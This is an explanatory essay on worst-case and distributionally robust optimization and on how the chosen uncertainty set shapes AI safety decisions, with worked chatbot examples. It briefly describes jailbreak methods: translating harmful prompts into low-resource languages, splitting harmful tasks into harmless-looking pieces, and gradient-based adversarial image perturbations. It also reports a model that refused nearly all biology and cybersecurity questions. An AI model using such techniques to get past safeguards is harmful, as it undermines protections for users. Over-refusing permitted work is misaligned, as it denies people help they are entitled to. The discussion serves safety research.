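# Who chooses the uncertainty set when alignment is optimized for the worst case

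## What a worst-case guarantee covers

Worst-case optimization is a way to choose between actions when nobody knows which of several situations will arise. The decision-maker lists the situations, finds the worst result each action could have across the list, and takes the action whose worst result is least bad. Statisticians, economists and engineers have used versions of this method since the 1940s. AI developers use it too, often without the name, when they train a model to withstand tampered inputs or test whether it will help a criminal. Their aim is alignment, which means getting an AI system to behave as the people responsible for it intend. Average behavior is a poor measure of alignment, because a model that behaves well in 999 conversations out of 1,000 may do all its harm in the other one.

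Before any of this can start, somebody has to write the list. The mathematics takes over only afterwards.

### The objective and the promise

A *loss* is a number for how bad an outcome is: money, injuries, wrong answers, whatever the decision maker wants less of. The *uncertainty set* is the collection of cases over which the decision maker takes the worst case. Write *L(x, u)* for the loss when the decision is *x* and the case is *u*, and *U* for the uncertainty set. The worst-case objective, which Qian, Wang and Wen (2015), in *A Composite Risk Measure Framework for Decision Making under Uncertainty*, give in essentially this form, is

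min over *x* of [ max over *u* in *U* of *L(x, u)* ]

For each decision, worst-case optimization finds the case in the uncertainty set where that decision loses most. It then chooses the decision whose largest loss is smallest.

In return, the decision maker gets a guarantee that the loss will be no more than that smallest number if the case that occurs is in *U*. *A Practical Guide to Robust Optimization* (Gorissen, Yanıkoğlu and den Hertog, 2015) states that, under the standard theory, the decision maker is responsible for the consequences "when, and only when" the data fall inside a set that the user specified beforehand.

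A worst-case guarantee covers only the cases in the uncertainty set. A decision may also do well in cases outside the set, but the guarantee gives no reason to expect it. Gorissen and colleagues give an extreme example in which the set contains a single point that has zero probability of being the true value. A decision built on that set can still satisfy its constraint half the time.

### A worked example

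Suppose a company must choose how its chatbot responds to requests. It could adopt policy P, which is generous, adopt policy Q, which is more guarded, or refuse everything. The losses in this example are invented.

| Policy | Ordinary use | Crude misuse | Misuse in another language | Misuse in harmless-looking pieces |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | 1 | 3 | 9 | 10 |
| Q | 2 | 4 | 5 | 10 |
| Refuse everything | 6 | 6 | 6 | 6 |

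At first the company considers only ordinary use and crude misuse, where someone asks outright, in English, for help with a crime. P's largest loss over those two cases is 3, compared with 4 for Q and 6 for refusal. The company therefore chooses P and can promise a loss of at most 3 in either case.

Then an employee points out that criminals speak other languages. Over the three cases now considered, the largest losses are 9 for P, 5 for Q and 6 for refusing everything, so Q is the best choice, with a guaranteed loss of at most 5. A colleague adds a case in which attackers split a harmful task into pieces that each look innocent, which neither P nor Q can recognise. The largest loss for both P and Q is now 10, so refusing everything becomes the best choice, with a largest loss of 6.

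The list grew, but the method and every number in the table stayed the same. Each addition also changed the company's *threat model*, its assumptions about what an attacker or a failure can do, and to what end.

If the company had stopped at two cases, the first harmful request in another language would have caused a loss of 9, three times the guaranteed maximum. The guarantee would still have been true because it didn't cover that request.

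The result depends a good deal on refusal's score of 6. Refusal would win on every list if it scored 0, and at 4 it would already beat Q on the list of three. Developers do not treat refusal as harmless. Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (2026), which sets out how the company wants its Claude models to behave, says that "unhelpfulness is never trivially 'safe'" and that failing to help has a real downside in most cases, though it is sometimes justified. Someone has to judge how large that downside is before the worst-case method can run.

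### Radius, and sets made of mixtures

Often a designer knows the possible cases but not how common each will be. The uncertainty set then contains probability distributions, each a different mixture of those cases, and the designer picks the decision with the lowest average loss under the worst mixture. This method, called distributionally robust optimization (DRO), is meant to protect against *distribution shift*, a difference between the data a system was trained on and the data it receives in use.

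Suppose the company's records show 90 percent ordinary use, 8 percent crude misuse and 2 percent misuse in another language. On that mixture, P's average loss is 1.32 and Q's is 2.22. The company now allows for some share of requests moving from one case to another. That share is the *radius*, which determines how far the set extends from its central mixture. Kuhn, Shafiee and Wiesemann (2024) explain in their survey, *Distributionally Robust Optimization*, that a designer can shrink such a set until only the central distribution is left.

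With a radius of zero, P does better than Q. The worst shift for either policy moves requests from ordinary use to misuse in another language, and each percentage point moved adds 0.08 to P's average and 0.03 to Q's. The two averages are equal at a shift of 18 points. A company that allows for a shift of 10 points will therefore deploy P, and one that allows for 25 will deploy Q, even though both use the same records and consider the same three cases.

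The kind of set matters as well as its size. *Robustness Measures in Distributionally Robust Optimization* (Gotoh, Kim and Lim, 2025) gives the example of a shop that must order stock before it knows demand. Each item costs 2 and sells for 10, leftovers are worthless, and every customer who leaves without an item costs the shop 4. Demand is usually low and occasionally very high. Minimizing the average cost over 100 sample demands gives an order of 24 items.

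One common uncertainty set, which uses a chi-squared measure to limit how far the probabilities may stray, raises the order to 44. Another, the "budgeted" set, lowers it to 18. Each order is robust by the standard of its own set, but by the chi-squared standard the order of 18 is *less* robust than the plain 24, because it leaves the shop more exposed to the rare very large losses. Gotoh and colleagues conclude that "a decision is only robust with respect to an uncertainty set". They recommend first finding where the plain solution is fragile, then picking a set that targets that weakness. For this shop that favours the chi-squared set, but somebody still has to decide which fragility to care about.

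Qian and colleagues point out that only a few types of uncertainty set lead to problems that a computer can solve efficiently, so a set's shape may depend as much on what the software can handle as on the actual uncertainty.

### How a set fails

An uncertainty set can omit a case that occurs in practice. The literature review *LLM Safety Alignment in Low-Resource Languages* (2026) describes a real example of the table's language column, a 2023 experiment on GPT-4, then OpenAI's leading model. Harmful English prompts got past the model's safeguards 79 percent of the time when translated into languages with little training data, compared with under 15 percent for languages with plenty.

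More recent evidence shows a smaller gap. *Multilingual Joint Testing Exercise* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026) describes a test of two freely downloadable models in ten languages, run by government bodies and led by Singapore's AI Safety Institute. Overall safety in every language came within about 10 to 15 percent of the English result. The models were much weaker against jailbreaks, which are prompts written to get around a model's safeguards. In Japanese, Korean and Kiswahili, at least one of the models handled only about half of them acceptably. On privacy, the models did worse in English than in the other languages.

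The models and prompts differ too much from those of 2023 to show a trend, and the reported results come from a single run per language. Still, Japanese and Korean are well-known languages, and few people would have guessed that English would do worse on privacy. A designer who lists only the cases that look dangerous may well miss others that are. The institutes also chose which ten languages to test. They wanted a mix of well and poorly resourced languages, and they had fluent speakers of these ten.

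A set can also include cases that should not count. If cutting a task into harmless-looking pieces gives an attacker nothing that a search engine would not, the 10s in the last column are a mistake. They distort the choice of policy even when they do not push the company into refusing everything. In the version with mixtures and a radius of 30 points, Q wins with three cases, 3.12 to 3.72. With the mistaken case added, P wins, 4.02 to 4.62, because the worst shift now moves every shifted request to a case where P and Q do equally badly, and only their everyday performance separates them. The mistaken case has replaced a real threat as the worst case, so the company deploys P, the policy that is weakest in other languages.

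Kuhn and colleagues describe a milder form of the problem in statistics. A set that contains every distribution with a given mean and variance always includes some implausible ones, which a designer with plenty of data could safely rule out. Developers sometimes include such cases knowingly. Anthropic chose "a wider safety margin" for the cybersecurity safeguards of its Claude Fable 5.1 model, and accepted that its classifiers, which screen requests, would still block some harmless ones.

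Finally, a set can be so wide that it leads to a useless decision, as when refusal won in the table. *Globalized Adversarial Regret Optimization* (Kurtz and van Parys, 2026) gives the example of a firm choosing a site for a delivery hub. Each customer's frustration grows with the square of their distance from the hub. When the set has a radius of zero, the best site is the average of the predicted customer locations. As the radius grows, the best site moves away from that average. Once the radius is large enough, the set contains every possible arrangement of customers, and the best site is the centre of the region, regardless of the data. The firm would build inland even if it knew that nearly all its customers lived in one coastal city. In a large region, the guarantee for the central site is also very weak, because it allows for every customer living at the far edge.

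Something close to this has happened with chatbots, though only in certain subjects. According to *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, the testing firm Vals AI found that Claude Fable 5 refused nearly 100 percent of questions on biology and cybersecurity. An older model could answer in its place, which softened the effect for users. Fable 5.1's safeguards block fewer harmless requests than Fable 5's did at launch.

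Narrowing an uncertainty set after seeing how it affects the solution is normal and sensible engineering. Gorissen and colleagues recommend redefining the set, or postponing some decisions until more is known, if the solution turns out "too conservative". But this also lets a company that dislikes a solution that refuses everything remove the last column from its list and get Q back, whether or not attackers still split up their requests.

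### Why not include everything

Covering every case would prevent dangerous omissions, but the work required is one obstacle. The Frontier Model Forum's *Emerging Practices for Multilingual Evaluations for CBRN and Advanced Cyber Risks* (2026), an industry body's brief on tests for weapons-related and hacking risks, notes that most multilingual safety benchmarks cover 10 to 20 of the world's more than 7,000 languages. It acknowledges that no testing programme could cover them all in full depth. It suggests tiers instead, with thorough tests for priority languages and a minimum safety floor for those with few resources, though someone still has to decide which languages belong in each tier. For jailbreaks, it recommends broader coverage because an attacker can use any language.

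Even with unlimited labour, listing every possible case would not help, because the method could then no longer rank the options. The table could also include a person in a medical emergency whom P and Q would help but refusal would leave to die, at a loss of 10. All three policies would then have a largest loss of 10, and the method could not choose between them. Nearly any decision ends in disaster in some conceivable situation, so if the set includes all those situations, the worst case is a disaster whatever one does.

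A designer also cannot always build the set from the cases that a proof leaves possible. Kurtz and van Parys point out that modern machine-learning predictions are often accurate, but the only provable error bounds for them are enormous. A set wide enough to match the proven bound is too wide to use, and choosing a narrower one requires a judgement that goes beyond the proof.

If we minimize regret instead of worst-case loss, the choice between P and Q, the two policies that anyone would want to deploy, still depends on the list of cases. Regret, which the statistician Leonard Savage proposed minimizing in 1951, is the gap between the loss a decision incurs and the lowest loss available in the same case. On the original table, minimizing the largest regret does rule out blanket refusal. With all four cases, P and Q tie at a largest regret of 4, and refusal has 5, since refusing an ordinary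 request incurs a loss of 6 where P would have incurred 1. But with two cases minimizing regret selects P, and with three it selects Q, just as the worst-case rule did.

### Who writes the list

The same choice appears in AI work under several names. In group DRO, developers train a model to protect the worst-off of several named groups in the data. The set is the list of groups, and it usually comes from whoever designed or labelled the dataset. In adversarial training, developers train a model on inputs altered to make it fail. The set is the range of alterations they allow, which researchers tend to fix themselves when they write down a threat model. In red teaming, testers deliberately try to make a system misbehave to find its faults first. The set is the scope, meaning the harms, systems and methods they are told to cover, and the company or public institute that commissions the exercise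 normally decides it. A safety case is a structured argument that a system is safe enough for a stated use. Its set is a list of hazards, or possible sources of harm, which the developer usually draws up, sometimes starting from categories of risk that lawmakers have written.

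## 1950 to 2021: from assumed ranges to sets fitted to data

In 1950 the statistician Abraham Wald published a general theory of decisions based on the worst case. A statistician lists every model that might have produced the data, then picks the procedure whose largest expected loss under any of those models is smallest. This is the minimax rule, which the chatbot company followed when it compared policies by their largest loss. Wald assumed that the set contains the true model. Most decision theorists after him did too, as Cerreia-Vioglio, Hansen and colleagues (2021) point out in *Making Decisions under Model Misspecification*.

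Sometimes an assumed range is certain to include the true value, as when a statistician allows for every possible share of faulty bulbs in a crate, from 0 to 1. Nobody can write down an equally complete range for the ways people will misuse a chatbot.

### Regret adds a second list

As an alternative to minimax, Savage proposed minimizing the largest regret, which is the shortfall from the best available option in each case. Here is the company's table in terms of regret.

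| Policy | Ordinary use | Crude misuse | Misuse in another language | Misuse in harmless-looking pieces | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | 0 | 0 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| Q | 1 | 1 | 0 | 4 | 4 |
| Refuse everything | 5 | 3 | 1 | 0 | 5 |

Refusal now comes last, though the choice between P and Q still moves with the list of cases.

The regret comparison also depends on the list of *options*. Suppose management rules out blanket refusal before the comparison starts. The lowest available loss in the pieces column then rises from 6 to 10, so neither P nor Q has any regret there. P's largest regret is still 4, but Q's falls to 1, so Q wins. Q had tied with P only because the list included blanket refusal, which nobody was going to pick. Minimax doesn't have this problem, because each option's score depends only on its own losses. A company that adopts regret to escape the influence of one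 debatable list therefore has to defend both that list and its list of options.

### Sets of probabilities

Neither rule weighs the cases by how likely they are. People often want to do so but have only a vague idea of the odds. Daniel Ellsberg made this difficulty precise with a thought experiment in 1961. An urn holds 30 red balls and 60 that are black or yellow in an unknown proportion. Many people would rather bet on drawing red than on drawing black for the same prize. Many would also rather bet on "black or yellow" than on "red or yellow".

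No single set of odds supports both choices. A person who prefers red to black must think red is more likely. Adding yellow to both bets shouldn't change that, yet preferring "black or yellow" to "red or yellow" makes sense only if black is more likely than red.

Itzhak Gilboa and David Schmeidler showed in 1989 how both choices can be reasonable. They replaced the single probability distribution with a set *C* of distributions, which economists call a set of priors. Formenti (2026), in *Self-Confirming Equilibrium under Model Misspecification*, a master's thesis that surveys this literature, gives their rule for the value of an action *f*:

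min over *p* in *C* of [ average of *u*(*f*) under *p* ]

Here *u* measures how good an outcome is, so the worst case is a minimum rather than a maximum. For the urn, let *C* contain every mixture with a share of black balls between 0 and 2/3. The worst-case chance of winning is 1/3 for red, 0 for black, 2/3 for "black or yellow", and 1/3 for "red or yellow". A person who maximizes the worst-case chance therefore makes both popular choices. Kuhn and colleagues describe this theory as an underpinning of DRO, which applies the same rule to losses.

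Theorists disagree about what such a set represents. On one reading, it represents the available information. The label on the urn allows any number of black balls from 0 to 60, so *C* should span that range.

But Gilboa and Schmeidler's theorem goes from choices to the set. It shows that anyone whose choices obey certain axioms acts as if they held some set of priors and took the worst case over it. Suppose two people have read the same label and value money in proportion to its amount. One would pay nothing for a ticket worth $100 if the ball is black, and so acts as if black might have probability 0. The other would pay up to $25, and so acts as if black had a probability of at least 1/4. If the second person's set runs from 1/4 to 5/12, it also produces both of Ellsberg's choices. The two people have the same information but different sets, so the set looks more like a measure of caution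 than of information.

Formenti's reading is strongly subjective. On this account, someone who claims that the truth lies in the set is taking a stance toward their own models, which commits them to the view that further evidence would make their beliefs settle on a member of the set. Cerreia-Vioglio and colleagues allow both readings. In their theory, one person may take the worst case over a set because they know that the true model is in it (an "information trait"). Another may do so without that knowledge, because they dislike not knowing which model is right but don't worry that all of them may be wrong (a "taste trait"). An observer who saw only their choices couldn't tell the two people apart.

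The same ambiguity arises when a company publishes a narrow set of threats. An outside reader can't tell from the set alone whether the company has evidence against the other threats or is just less worried about them.

In 2005, Klibanoff, Marinacci and Mukerji proposed a theory that separates a person's information from their caution. The person expresses their information by assigning a probability to each possible distribution, and their caution through a separate curve that shows how much they dislike not knowing which distribution is right. This demands a lot, because in the urn example, someone who couldn't assign a probability to drawing a black ball must now assign one to each of the 61 possible numbers of black balls.

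Kuhn and colleagues also cite psychology and neuroscience in support of the worst-case rule. People avoid unknown odds in insurance and financial markets, and rhesus macaques avoid them when gambling for juice. This evidence helps explain the rule's appeal, but a designer can't use it to decide which distributions to include in the uncertainty set.

### Boxes, ellipsoids and budgets

Engineers came to uncertainty sets through more practical problems. In 1973 the operations researcher Allen Soyster studied plans that must stay within fixed limits even though some of the numbers in them are uncertain. For example, a plant might make 100 products from one raw material, of which it has a limited stock. Each product may need up to one tonne more or less than expected, so the plant has to decide how large a reserve to hold.

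Soyster's method in effect sets every uncertain number to its worst value at once. The uncertainty set is a box, in which each number can take any value in its range regardless of the others. With this set, the reserve is 100 tonnes. Ben-Tal and Nemirovski, in *Robust Solutions of Uncertain Linear Programs*, call this kind of uncertainty "extremely conservative", since the numbers will hardly ever all be at their worst together.

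They accepted worst-case planning, since some limits must always hold. Ignoring small changes in the forces on a bridge may leave it severely unstable, and a chemical plant can't use more of a component than an earlier stage has produced. They objected to the corners of the box, where every error is extreme at the same time. They proposed using an ellipsoid, which is a stretched sphere and leaves out those corners, or the overlap of several ellipsoids.

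Ben-Tal and Nemirovski gave four reasons for using ellipsoids. Ellipsoids and their overlaps can approximate many other sets, a designer can describe an ellipsoid with a moderate amount of data, and ellipsoids sometimes arise naturally from statistics. The reason they labelled "most important" was that an ellipsoid turns the planning problem into a type that computers could by then solve on a very large scale. They acknowledged that too simple a shape can't represent the real uncertainty, while too complicated a shape makes the problem impossible to solve in practice.

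Dimitris Bertsimas and Melvyn Sim proposed another shape, the budget, in 2004. The designer picks a number Γ and protects the plan against any Γ of the uncertain numbers reaching their worst values together, while the rest stay as expected. At Γ = 0 the plan has no protection, and at Γ = 100 the set is Soyster's box again. The planning problem remains a linear program, the simplest and fastest kind to solve.

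A designer can choose Γ from a tolerance for failure. Suppose the *n* errors are independent, and each is as likely to be too high by a given amount as too low by it. The chance that the plan breaks its limit is then at most

e^(−Γ²/2*n*)

When every product has the same possible overrun, the plan fails only if the errors *z*₁ to *z*ₙ, each between −1 and 1, add up to more than Γ.

1. For any positive number *t*, Markov's inequality bounds the chance of failure by e^(−*t*Γ) times the average of e^(*t* × the sum of the errors).
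2. Because the errors are independent, that average is a product of *n* separate averages, one for each error.
3. Because each error is symmetric and no larger than 1, each of those averages is at most e^(*t*²/2).
4. The chance of failure is therefore at most e^(−*t*Γ + *nt*²/2). Choosing *t* = Γ/*n* makes this as small as possible and gives the bound.

For 100 errors and a 1 percent chance of failure, Γ must be the square root of 2 × 100 × ln 100, or about 30.3, so a reserve of about 30 tonnes is enough where Soyster's method requires 100. The bound is slightly conservative. If each error is equally likely to be −1 or 1, the sum exceeds 30 only about 0.1 percent of the time, and a budget of 24 would keep failures below 1 percent.

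All of this assumes that the errors are independent. If one bad shipment of raw material affects every product, the 100 errors move together, and with coin-flip errors the plan fails half the time for any budget below 100. With partial dependence, where the products fall into ten groups of ten and each group shares one coin flip, the budget of 30.3 fails 17 percent of the time instead of 1 percent, and even a budget of 60 fails slightly more than 1 percent of the time. An attacker can also make errors dependent, since someone who finds a prompt that works can send it again.

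The table below compares the shapes when the designer sets both the ellipsoid and the budget for a 1 percent chance of failure. The last column assumes that the plant ends up making only 30 of the 100 products.

| Shape | Errors it allows | Reserve, 100 products | Reserve, 30 products |
|---|---|---|---|
| Box | Every error anywhere from −1 to 1 | 100 | 30 |
| Ellipsoid | Squared errors add up to at most 9.2 | 30.3 | 16.6 |
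| Budget | No error beyond 1, and sizes add up to at most 30.3 | 30.3 | 30 |

With 30 products, the budget requires as much reserve as the box, because the designer fixed Γ before knowing how many products the plan would use. The ellipsoid's reserve adjusts to the number of products, but with a single product it would be 3 tonnes, even though the error can't exceed 1 tonne. Intersecting the ellipsoid with the box fixes this. A designer who prefers the budget here accepts a larger reserve in exchange for an easier computation.

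Sometimes the method also makes no use of what a designer knows. Ben-Tal and Nemirovski give an example with two uncertain numbers, each between 1/2 and 3/2, that always add up to 2. Each number appears in a different limit. For every possible pair, some decision satisfies both limits, but no single decision does so for all pairs, because it would have to satisfy one limit when the first number is at its lowest and the other when the second number is at its lowest. The designer knows that the two numbers can't be low together, but the robust problem would be exactly the same if they could.

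### Learning the set from data

Boxes and budgets start from ranges that somebody assumed. The set can instead be based on records. Herbert Scarf had taken a step in this direction in 1958, when he studied how much stock a shop should order if it knows only the mean and variance of demand. His set contained every distribution with that mean and variance. The worst of them puts all its probability on two levels of demand, which gives an exact formula for the order.

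Even unlimited data can't remove implausible members from such a set, as Sutter, Van Parys and Kuhn (2021) point out in *A General Framework for Optimal Data-Driven Optimization*. Later researchers therefore built sets that can shrink toward the truth.

Qian and colleagues describe a method in which the designer picks a statistical test and a confidence level, then includes every distribution that the test doesn't reject, given the data. The set is then a confidence region, meant to contain the true distribution with a probability of, say, 95 percent. The designer no longer has to justify including particular distributions, but still has to justify the choice of test and confidence level.

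Another method draws a ball of a chosen radius around the observed frequencies. The designer must decide how to measure distance between distributions. *Wasserstein distance* is the least movement of probability needed to turn one distribution into another, where each move counts as the amount of probability moved times the distance between the two outcomes. The designer sets the distances between outcomes by judging which changes are plausible. The chatbot company used a simple version, with all cases equally far apart, when it asked what would happen if some share of requests moved from one case to another. If it thinks that people who misuse the chatbot in English could easily switch languages, it can set a shorter distance between misuse in English and misuse in other languages, and the ball will then include larger shifts between them.

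*Relative entropy* measures how surprising one distribution would be if another were true. For observed frequencies *P′* and a candidate distribution *P*, it is

I(*P′*, *P*) = sum over outcomes *i* of *P′*(*i*) × log [ *P′*(*i*) / *P*(*i*) ]

Relative entropy is zero when the distribution of the data matches *P* and grows as the data become less likely under *P*. Researchers also use relative-entropy balls to train classifiers.

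Most earlier research put the two distributions in the opposite order, measuring I(*P*, *P′*). That distance is infinite if *P* gives any probability to an outcome missing from the data, so the ball excludes every such distribution. Van Parys, Mohajerin Esfahani and Kuhn (2017), in *From Data to Decisions*, object that an outcome can be possible even if it doesn't appear in a limited sample. With their ordering, a ball of radius *r* includes distributions that give an unseen outcome a probability of up to 1 − e^(−*r*), or 4.9 percent when *r* is 0.05.

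According to Salač, Kupper and Sutter (2025) in *Asymptotic Optimality in Data-Driven Decision Making*, most researchers choose the radius by cross-validation. They hold back part of the data, try several radii on the rest, and keep the one whose decision does best on the part held back. This often works well, but Salač and colleagues note that it lacks rigorous statistical guarantees.

A designer who wants a guarantee can choose a radius large enough for the ball to contain the true distribution with high probability, but this tends to make the ball bigger than necessary. The designer usually wants to avoid underestimating the loss of a decision. Sutter and colleagues report that researchers have obtained much tighter guarantees by pursuing that aim directly, without requiring the ball to contain the true distribution.

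### A theorem about the best set

Van Parys and colleagues asked whether one of these sets is best. They started without assuming any uncertainty set. In their setup, a decision maker has *T* independent samples from an unknown distribution over finitely many outcomes and wants a rule that turns the observed frequencies into a predicted loss for each decision. The rule could be nearly any continuous function of those frequencies.

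They call it *disappointment* when the true average loss turns out higher than the prediction. The obvious rule of predicting the sample's average loss can disappoint about half the time however much data there is, because sample averages fall below the truth about as often as above it. So they required the chance of disappointment to shrink at least as fast as e^(−*rT*) whatever the true distribution, where the decision maker picks the rate *r*. Among the rules that achieve this, they looked for the one with the lowest predictions, since a rule could avoid disappointment just by always predicting the largest possible loss.

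One rule is the least conservative for every decision and every possible set of observed frequencies. Its prediction is the worst average loss over all distributions *P* with I(*P′*, *P*) ≤ *r*, where I is relative entropy, *P′* is the observed frequencies, and *r* is the required rate. The rule is therefore a form of DRO with a relative-entropy ball as its uncertainty set.

The reason is Sanov's theorem. If the true distribution is *P*, the chance of observing frequencies close to *P′* shrinks roughly like e^(−*T* × I(*P′*, *P*)). If a candidate *P* lies outside the ball around the observed frequencies, data like these would be so rare under *P* that a rule can underestimate the loss under *P* and still meet the required rate. If *P* lies inside the ball, the data are not rare enough, and a rule that predicts less than the loss under *P* would underestimate the loss too often if *P* were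 true. The decision maker therefore has to account for every distribution in the ball and no others.

The same proof technique gives a guarantee for a fixed number of samples. With *d* possible outcomes, the chance of disappointment is at most (*T* + 1)^*d* × e^(−*rT*). If the chatbot company has sorted 1,000 requests into its four cases and wants at most a 1 percent chance of disappointment, it needs a radius of about 0.032. Even if none of the 1,000 requests was a harmful task split into harmless-looking pieces, the ball includes distributions in which such tasks make up as much as 3.2 percent of requests. With 10,000 requests, the radius falls to about 0.004 and the maximum share falls to 0.4 percent.

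This is about as principled as choosing an uncertainty set gets, because the set's shape and size follow mathematically from the decision maker's tolerance for disappointment. But the theorem requires independent samples from the same distribution that the decision will face. It accounts for the error from having too few records, but not for the possibility that next year's requests will differ from them. If the company collected its 1,000 requests before attackers learned to split up their tasks, and such attacks then rise to a fifth of all requests, the 1 percent guarantee no longer holds. If the company had never listed such attacks among the possible outcomes, every distribution in the ball would have given them zero probability. More data from the old source would make things worse in one respect, because the ball would shrink around the wrong distribution.

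Sutter and colleagues relaxed the premise that samples are independent, so their version also covers data such as a series in which each state influences the next. They show that the way the data arise determines the best shape for the uncertainty set. They still assume that the true process belongs to a known family.

Salač and colleagues go further and let the data come from several slightly different sources. The system may also meet a different distribution in use, as long as it lies within a distance *R* of a central one. No amount of data removes this kind of uncertainty. Their method finds a decision that limits regret, but the designer has to supply *R*. This second radius accounts for unforeseen shift, and the rate *r* doesn't help choose it.

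A designer could try to account for unforeseen requests without listing them. In the 1960s the statistician Peter Huber studied data in which a small share comes from an arbitrary source. The company could likewise assume that 5 percent of future requests will be of some unknown kind, with a loss of at most 10. But if it can't say how P and Q would differ on those requests, the assumption adds the same 0.5 to the worst-case average loss of each. The promised loss becomes more realistic, but the choice between P and Q depends entirely on the other 95 percent.

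### When every model may be wrong

Designers with little data often fit a model first, such as a bell curve, and draw the ball around it. Statisticians call the model *misspecified* if no version of it matches reality. Dellaporta, O'Hara and Damoulas (2025), in *Decision Making under Model Misspecification*, explain that the designer must then enlarge the ball until it includes the true distribution, which also brings in many distributions that are unlikely to occur.

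They illustrate this with a sample in which 20 percent of the points are outliers. The outliers distort a standard fitted model so much that the true distribution is at a relative-entropy distance of 0.38 from it, while a distribution with much too high a mean is only 0.18 away. Any ball around the model that is large enough to include the true distribution also includes the bad one. Dellaporta and colleagues use a fitting method that outliers affect less and a different measure of distance. The true distribution is then at 0.55 and the bad one at 0.65, so a ball can include the true distribution and exclude the bad one. In their tests on stock ordering and investment, decisions from these sets did better on new data than decisions from earlier methods. However, the designer needs some idea of what is wrong with the model to know that this kind of remedy is appropriate.

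Cerreia-Vioglio and colleagues treat the suspicion that every model is wrong as part of the decision itself. Their decision maker has a set *M* of serious models, each with a scientific or practical case behind it. Around these lie all the other distributions, which nobody has any particular reason to believe. The decision maker takes the others into account too, but at a discount that grows with their distance from *M*. In terms of losses, the score of a decision *x* in the main version of the theory is

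max over all *p* of [ average loss of *x* under *p* − λ × min over *q* in *M* of I(*p*, *q*) ]

and the decision with the lowest score wins. The number λ sets the price of straying from the serious models. When λ is infinite, only the models in *M* count, and the rule becomes Wald's. A smaller λ expresses a greater fear that all the serious models are wrong.

The company's example shows how λ works. If *M* contains only one model, the recorded mixture of 90 percent ordinary use, 8 percent crude misuse and 2 percent misuse in another language, the score simplifies to λ × log [ average of e^(loss/λ) ].

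| λ | Score of P | Score of Q | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Infinite | 1.32 | 2.22 | P |
| 3 | 1.89 | 2.31 | P |
| 2 | 2.59 | 2.38 | Q |
| Close to 0 | 9 | 5 | Q |

The choice changes at a λ of about 2.2. As λ approaches zero, the scores approach the largest losses in the three recorded cases, so extreme caution gives the same result as plain minimax.

The decision maker sets λ. Cerreia-Vioglio and colleagues prove that if a person's choices obey certain axioms across different sets of models, those choices determine a unique penalty once the scale for measuring outcomes is fixed. An economist could in principle work out a company's λ by watching it decide. This would measure how much the company distrusts its models, but the theory has no rule for how much it should distrust them. The theory does separate reasons to believe a model, which go into *M*, from distrust of all the models, which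 goes into λ. A set of priors combines the two.

The set of serious models and λ aren't fully independent in practice. With λ fixed, adding a serious model never improves the best available score. Cerreia-Vioglio and colleagues acknowledge that a decision maker who has added models may have less reason to fear that all are wrong, and might then raise λ. The decision maker also chooses how much to raise it.

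The criterion also leaves the gap that matters most for unforeseen cases, because it guards against wrong probabilities only for outcomes that some model in *M* already allows. The formula measures distance in the order that Van Parys and colleagues criticized, so if every model in *M* gives an outcome a probability of zero, the penalty for any distribution that includes that outcome is infinite, whatever the value of λ. The company's records contain no misuse in harmless-looking pieces, so the loss of 10 from such misuse never enters the table above, even at the highest level of fear.

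Formenti has since extended the theory to games in which players meet repeatedly, see only part of what the others do, and suspect that their beliefs about the others are wrong. In the resulting equilibrium, each player responds to a set of conjectures that their feedback can't refute. More informative feedback narrows the range of possible equilibria. But the feedback depends on how people play, so a wrong conjecture can persist indefinitely if nobody does anything that would reveal the error. A chatbot company could have a similar problem if it blocked every request of a certain kind and never found out how many were harmless.

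## 2014 onward: adversarial training against small changes to an image

Image classifiers are easier to check than a chatbot's refusals, because anyone can alter a picture and see whether the classifier's answer changes. In a 2014 paper, Christian Szegedy and colleagues took images that a leading classifier labelled correctly and changed the pixel values so slightly that people could usually see no difference. The classifier then mislabelled them. Researchers call an image altered in this way an adversarial example.

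Adversarial training on slightly altered images became the standard defence. Developers first have to decide which alterations to search. The set of those alterations, called the *perturbation set*, is the uncertainty set.

### Why researchers measured pixels

Ideally, the set would contain every alteration that leaves the right answer unchanged. But only a person can judge whether an altered picture of a cat still looks like a cat, and training has to test millions of alterations. Researchers therefore used a stand-in that a computer can check quickly, the distance between pixel values. This assumes, as Carlini, Athalye and colleagues explain in *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (2019), that a small enough change never alters what the picture shows.

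A computer stores an image as a list of numbers. Much of this research uses CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes such as cats and trucks. Each photograph has 32 × 32 pixels with three colour values per pixel, or 3,072 numbers between 0 and 255. The *max norm* of an alteration is the largest change to any of those numbers. The *Euclidean norm* is the square root of the sum of the squared changes. Some researchers instead measure an alteration by counting the pixels it changes.

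A limit on the max norm produces Soyster's box, and a limit on the Euclidean norm produces a ball, the simplest ellipsoid. Ben-Tal and Nemirovski disliked the box because independent errors hardly ever reach their worst values together. But an attacker sets all 3,072 numbers at once and can choose a corner of the box. The fast gradient sign method, an early attack, does this by changing every number by the full amount allowed, in whichever direction increases the classifier's loss.

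In *Exploiting Excessive Invariance Caused by Norm-Bounded Adversarial Robustness*, Jacobsen, Behrmann and colleagues (2019) recall that the norm-limited problem began as a toy task for comparing models on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits.

### The search and the update

Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, gave adversarial training its usual form. Write *x* for an image, *y* for its correct label, θ for the model's adjustable numbers, δ for an alteration and *S* for the perturbation set. The objective is

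min over θ of [ average over images of ( max over δ in *S* of *L*(θ, *x* + δ, *y*) ) ]

Formulas of this type have been traced back to Wald. In adversarial training, the developer takes the worst case for each image separately and then averages over images, so a model can score well overall and still fail on some images every time.

Training on CIFAR-10 goes like this:

1. The developer takes a batch of labelled images and adds a small random alteration to each, within the allowed limit.
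2. For every number in the image, the computer works out which direction of change would increase the model's loss. It moves each number 2 units that way.
3. If any number has moved more than 8 units from its original value, the computer pulls it back to the limit. It then repeats the search from step 2, seven times in all.
4. The developer updates the model to reduce its loss on the altered images, keeping the original labels, and moves on to the next batch.

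Steps 1 to 3 are the inner search for the worst allowed alteration, and step 4 is the outer update. Under certain conditions, an update computed at the worst alteration reduces the worst-case loss (Danskin's theorem). Neural networks don't strictly meet those conditions, and the search finds only an approximate worst case, but in practice the loss fell steadily.

Nobody can check all the alterations in the box, so Mądry and colleagues tested the search by restarting it from 100,000 random points around each of several images. The final losses clustered closely, with no extreme outliers. The researchers conjectured that no other attack using the same kind of information would do much better, though isolated worse cases could still exist.

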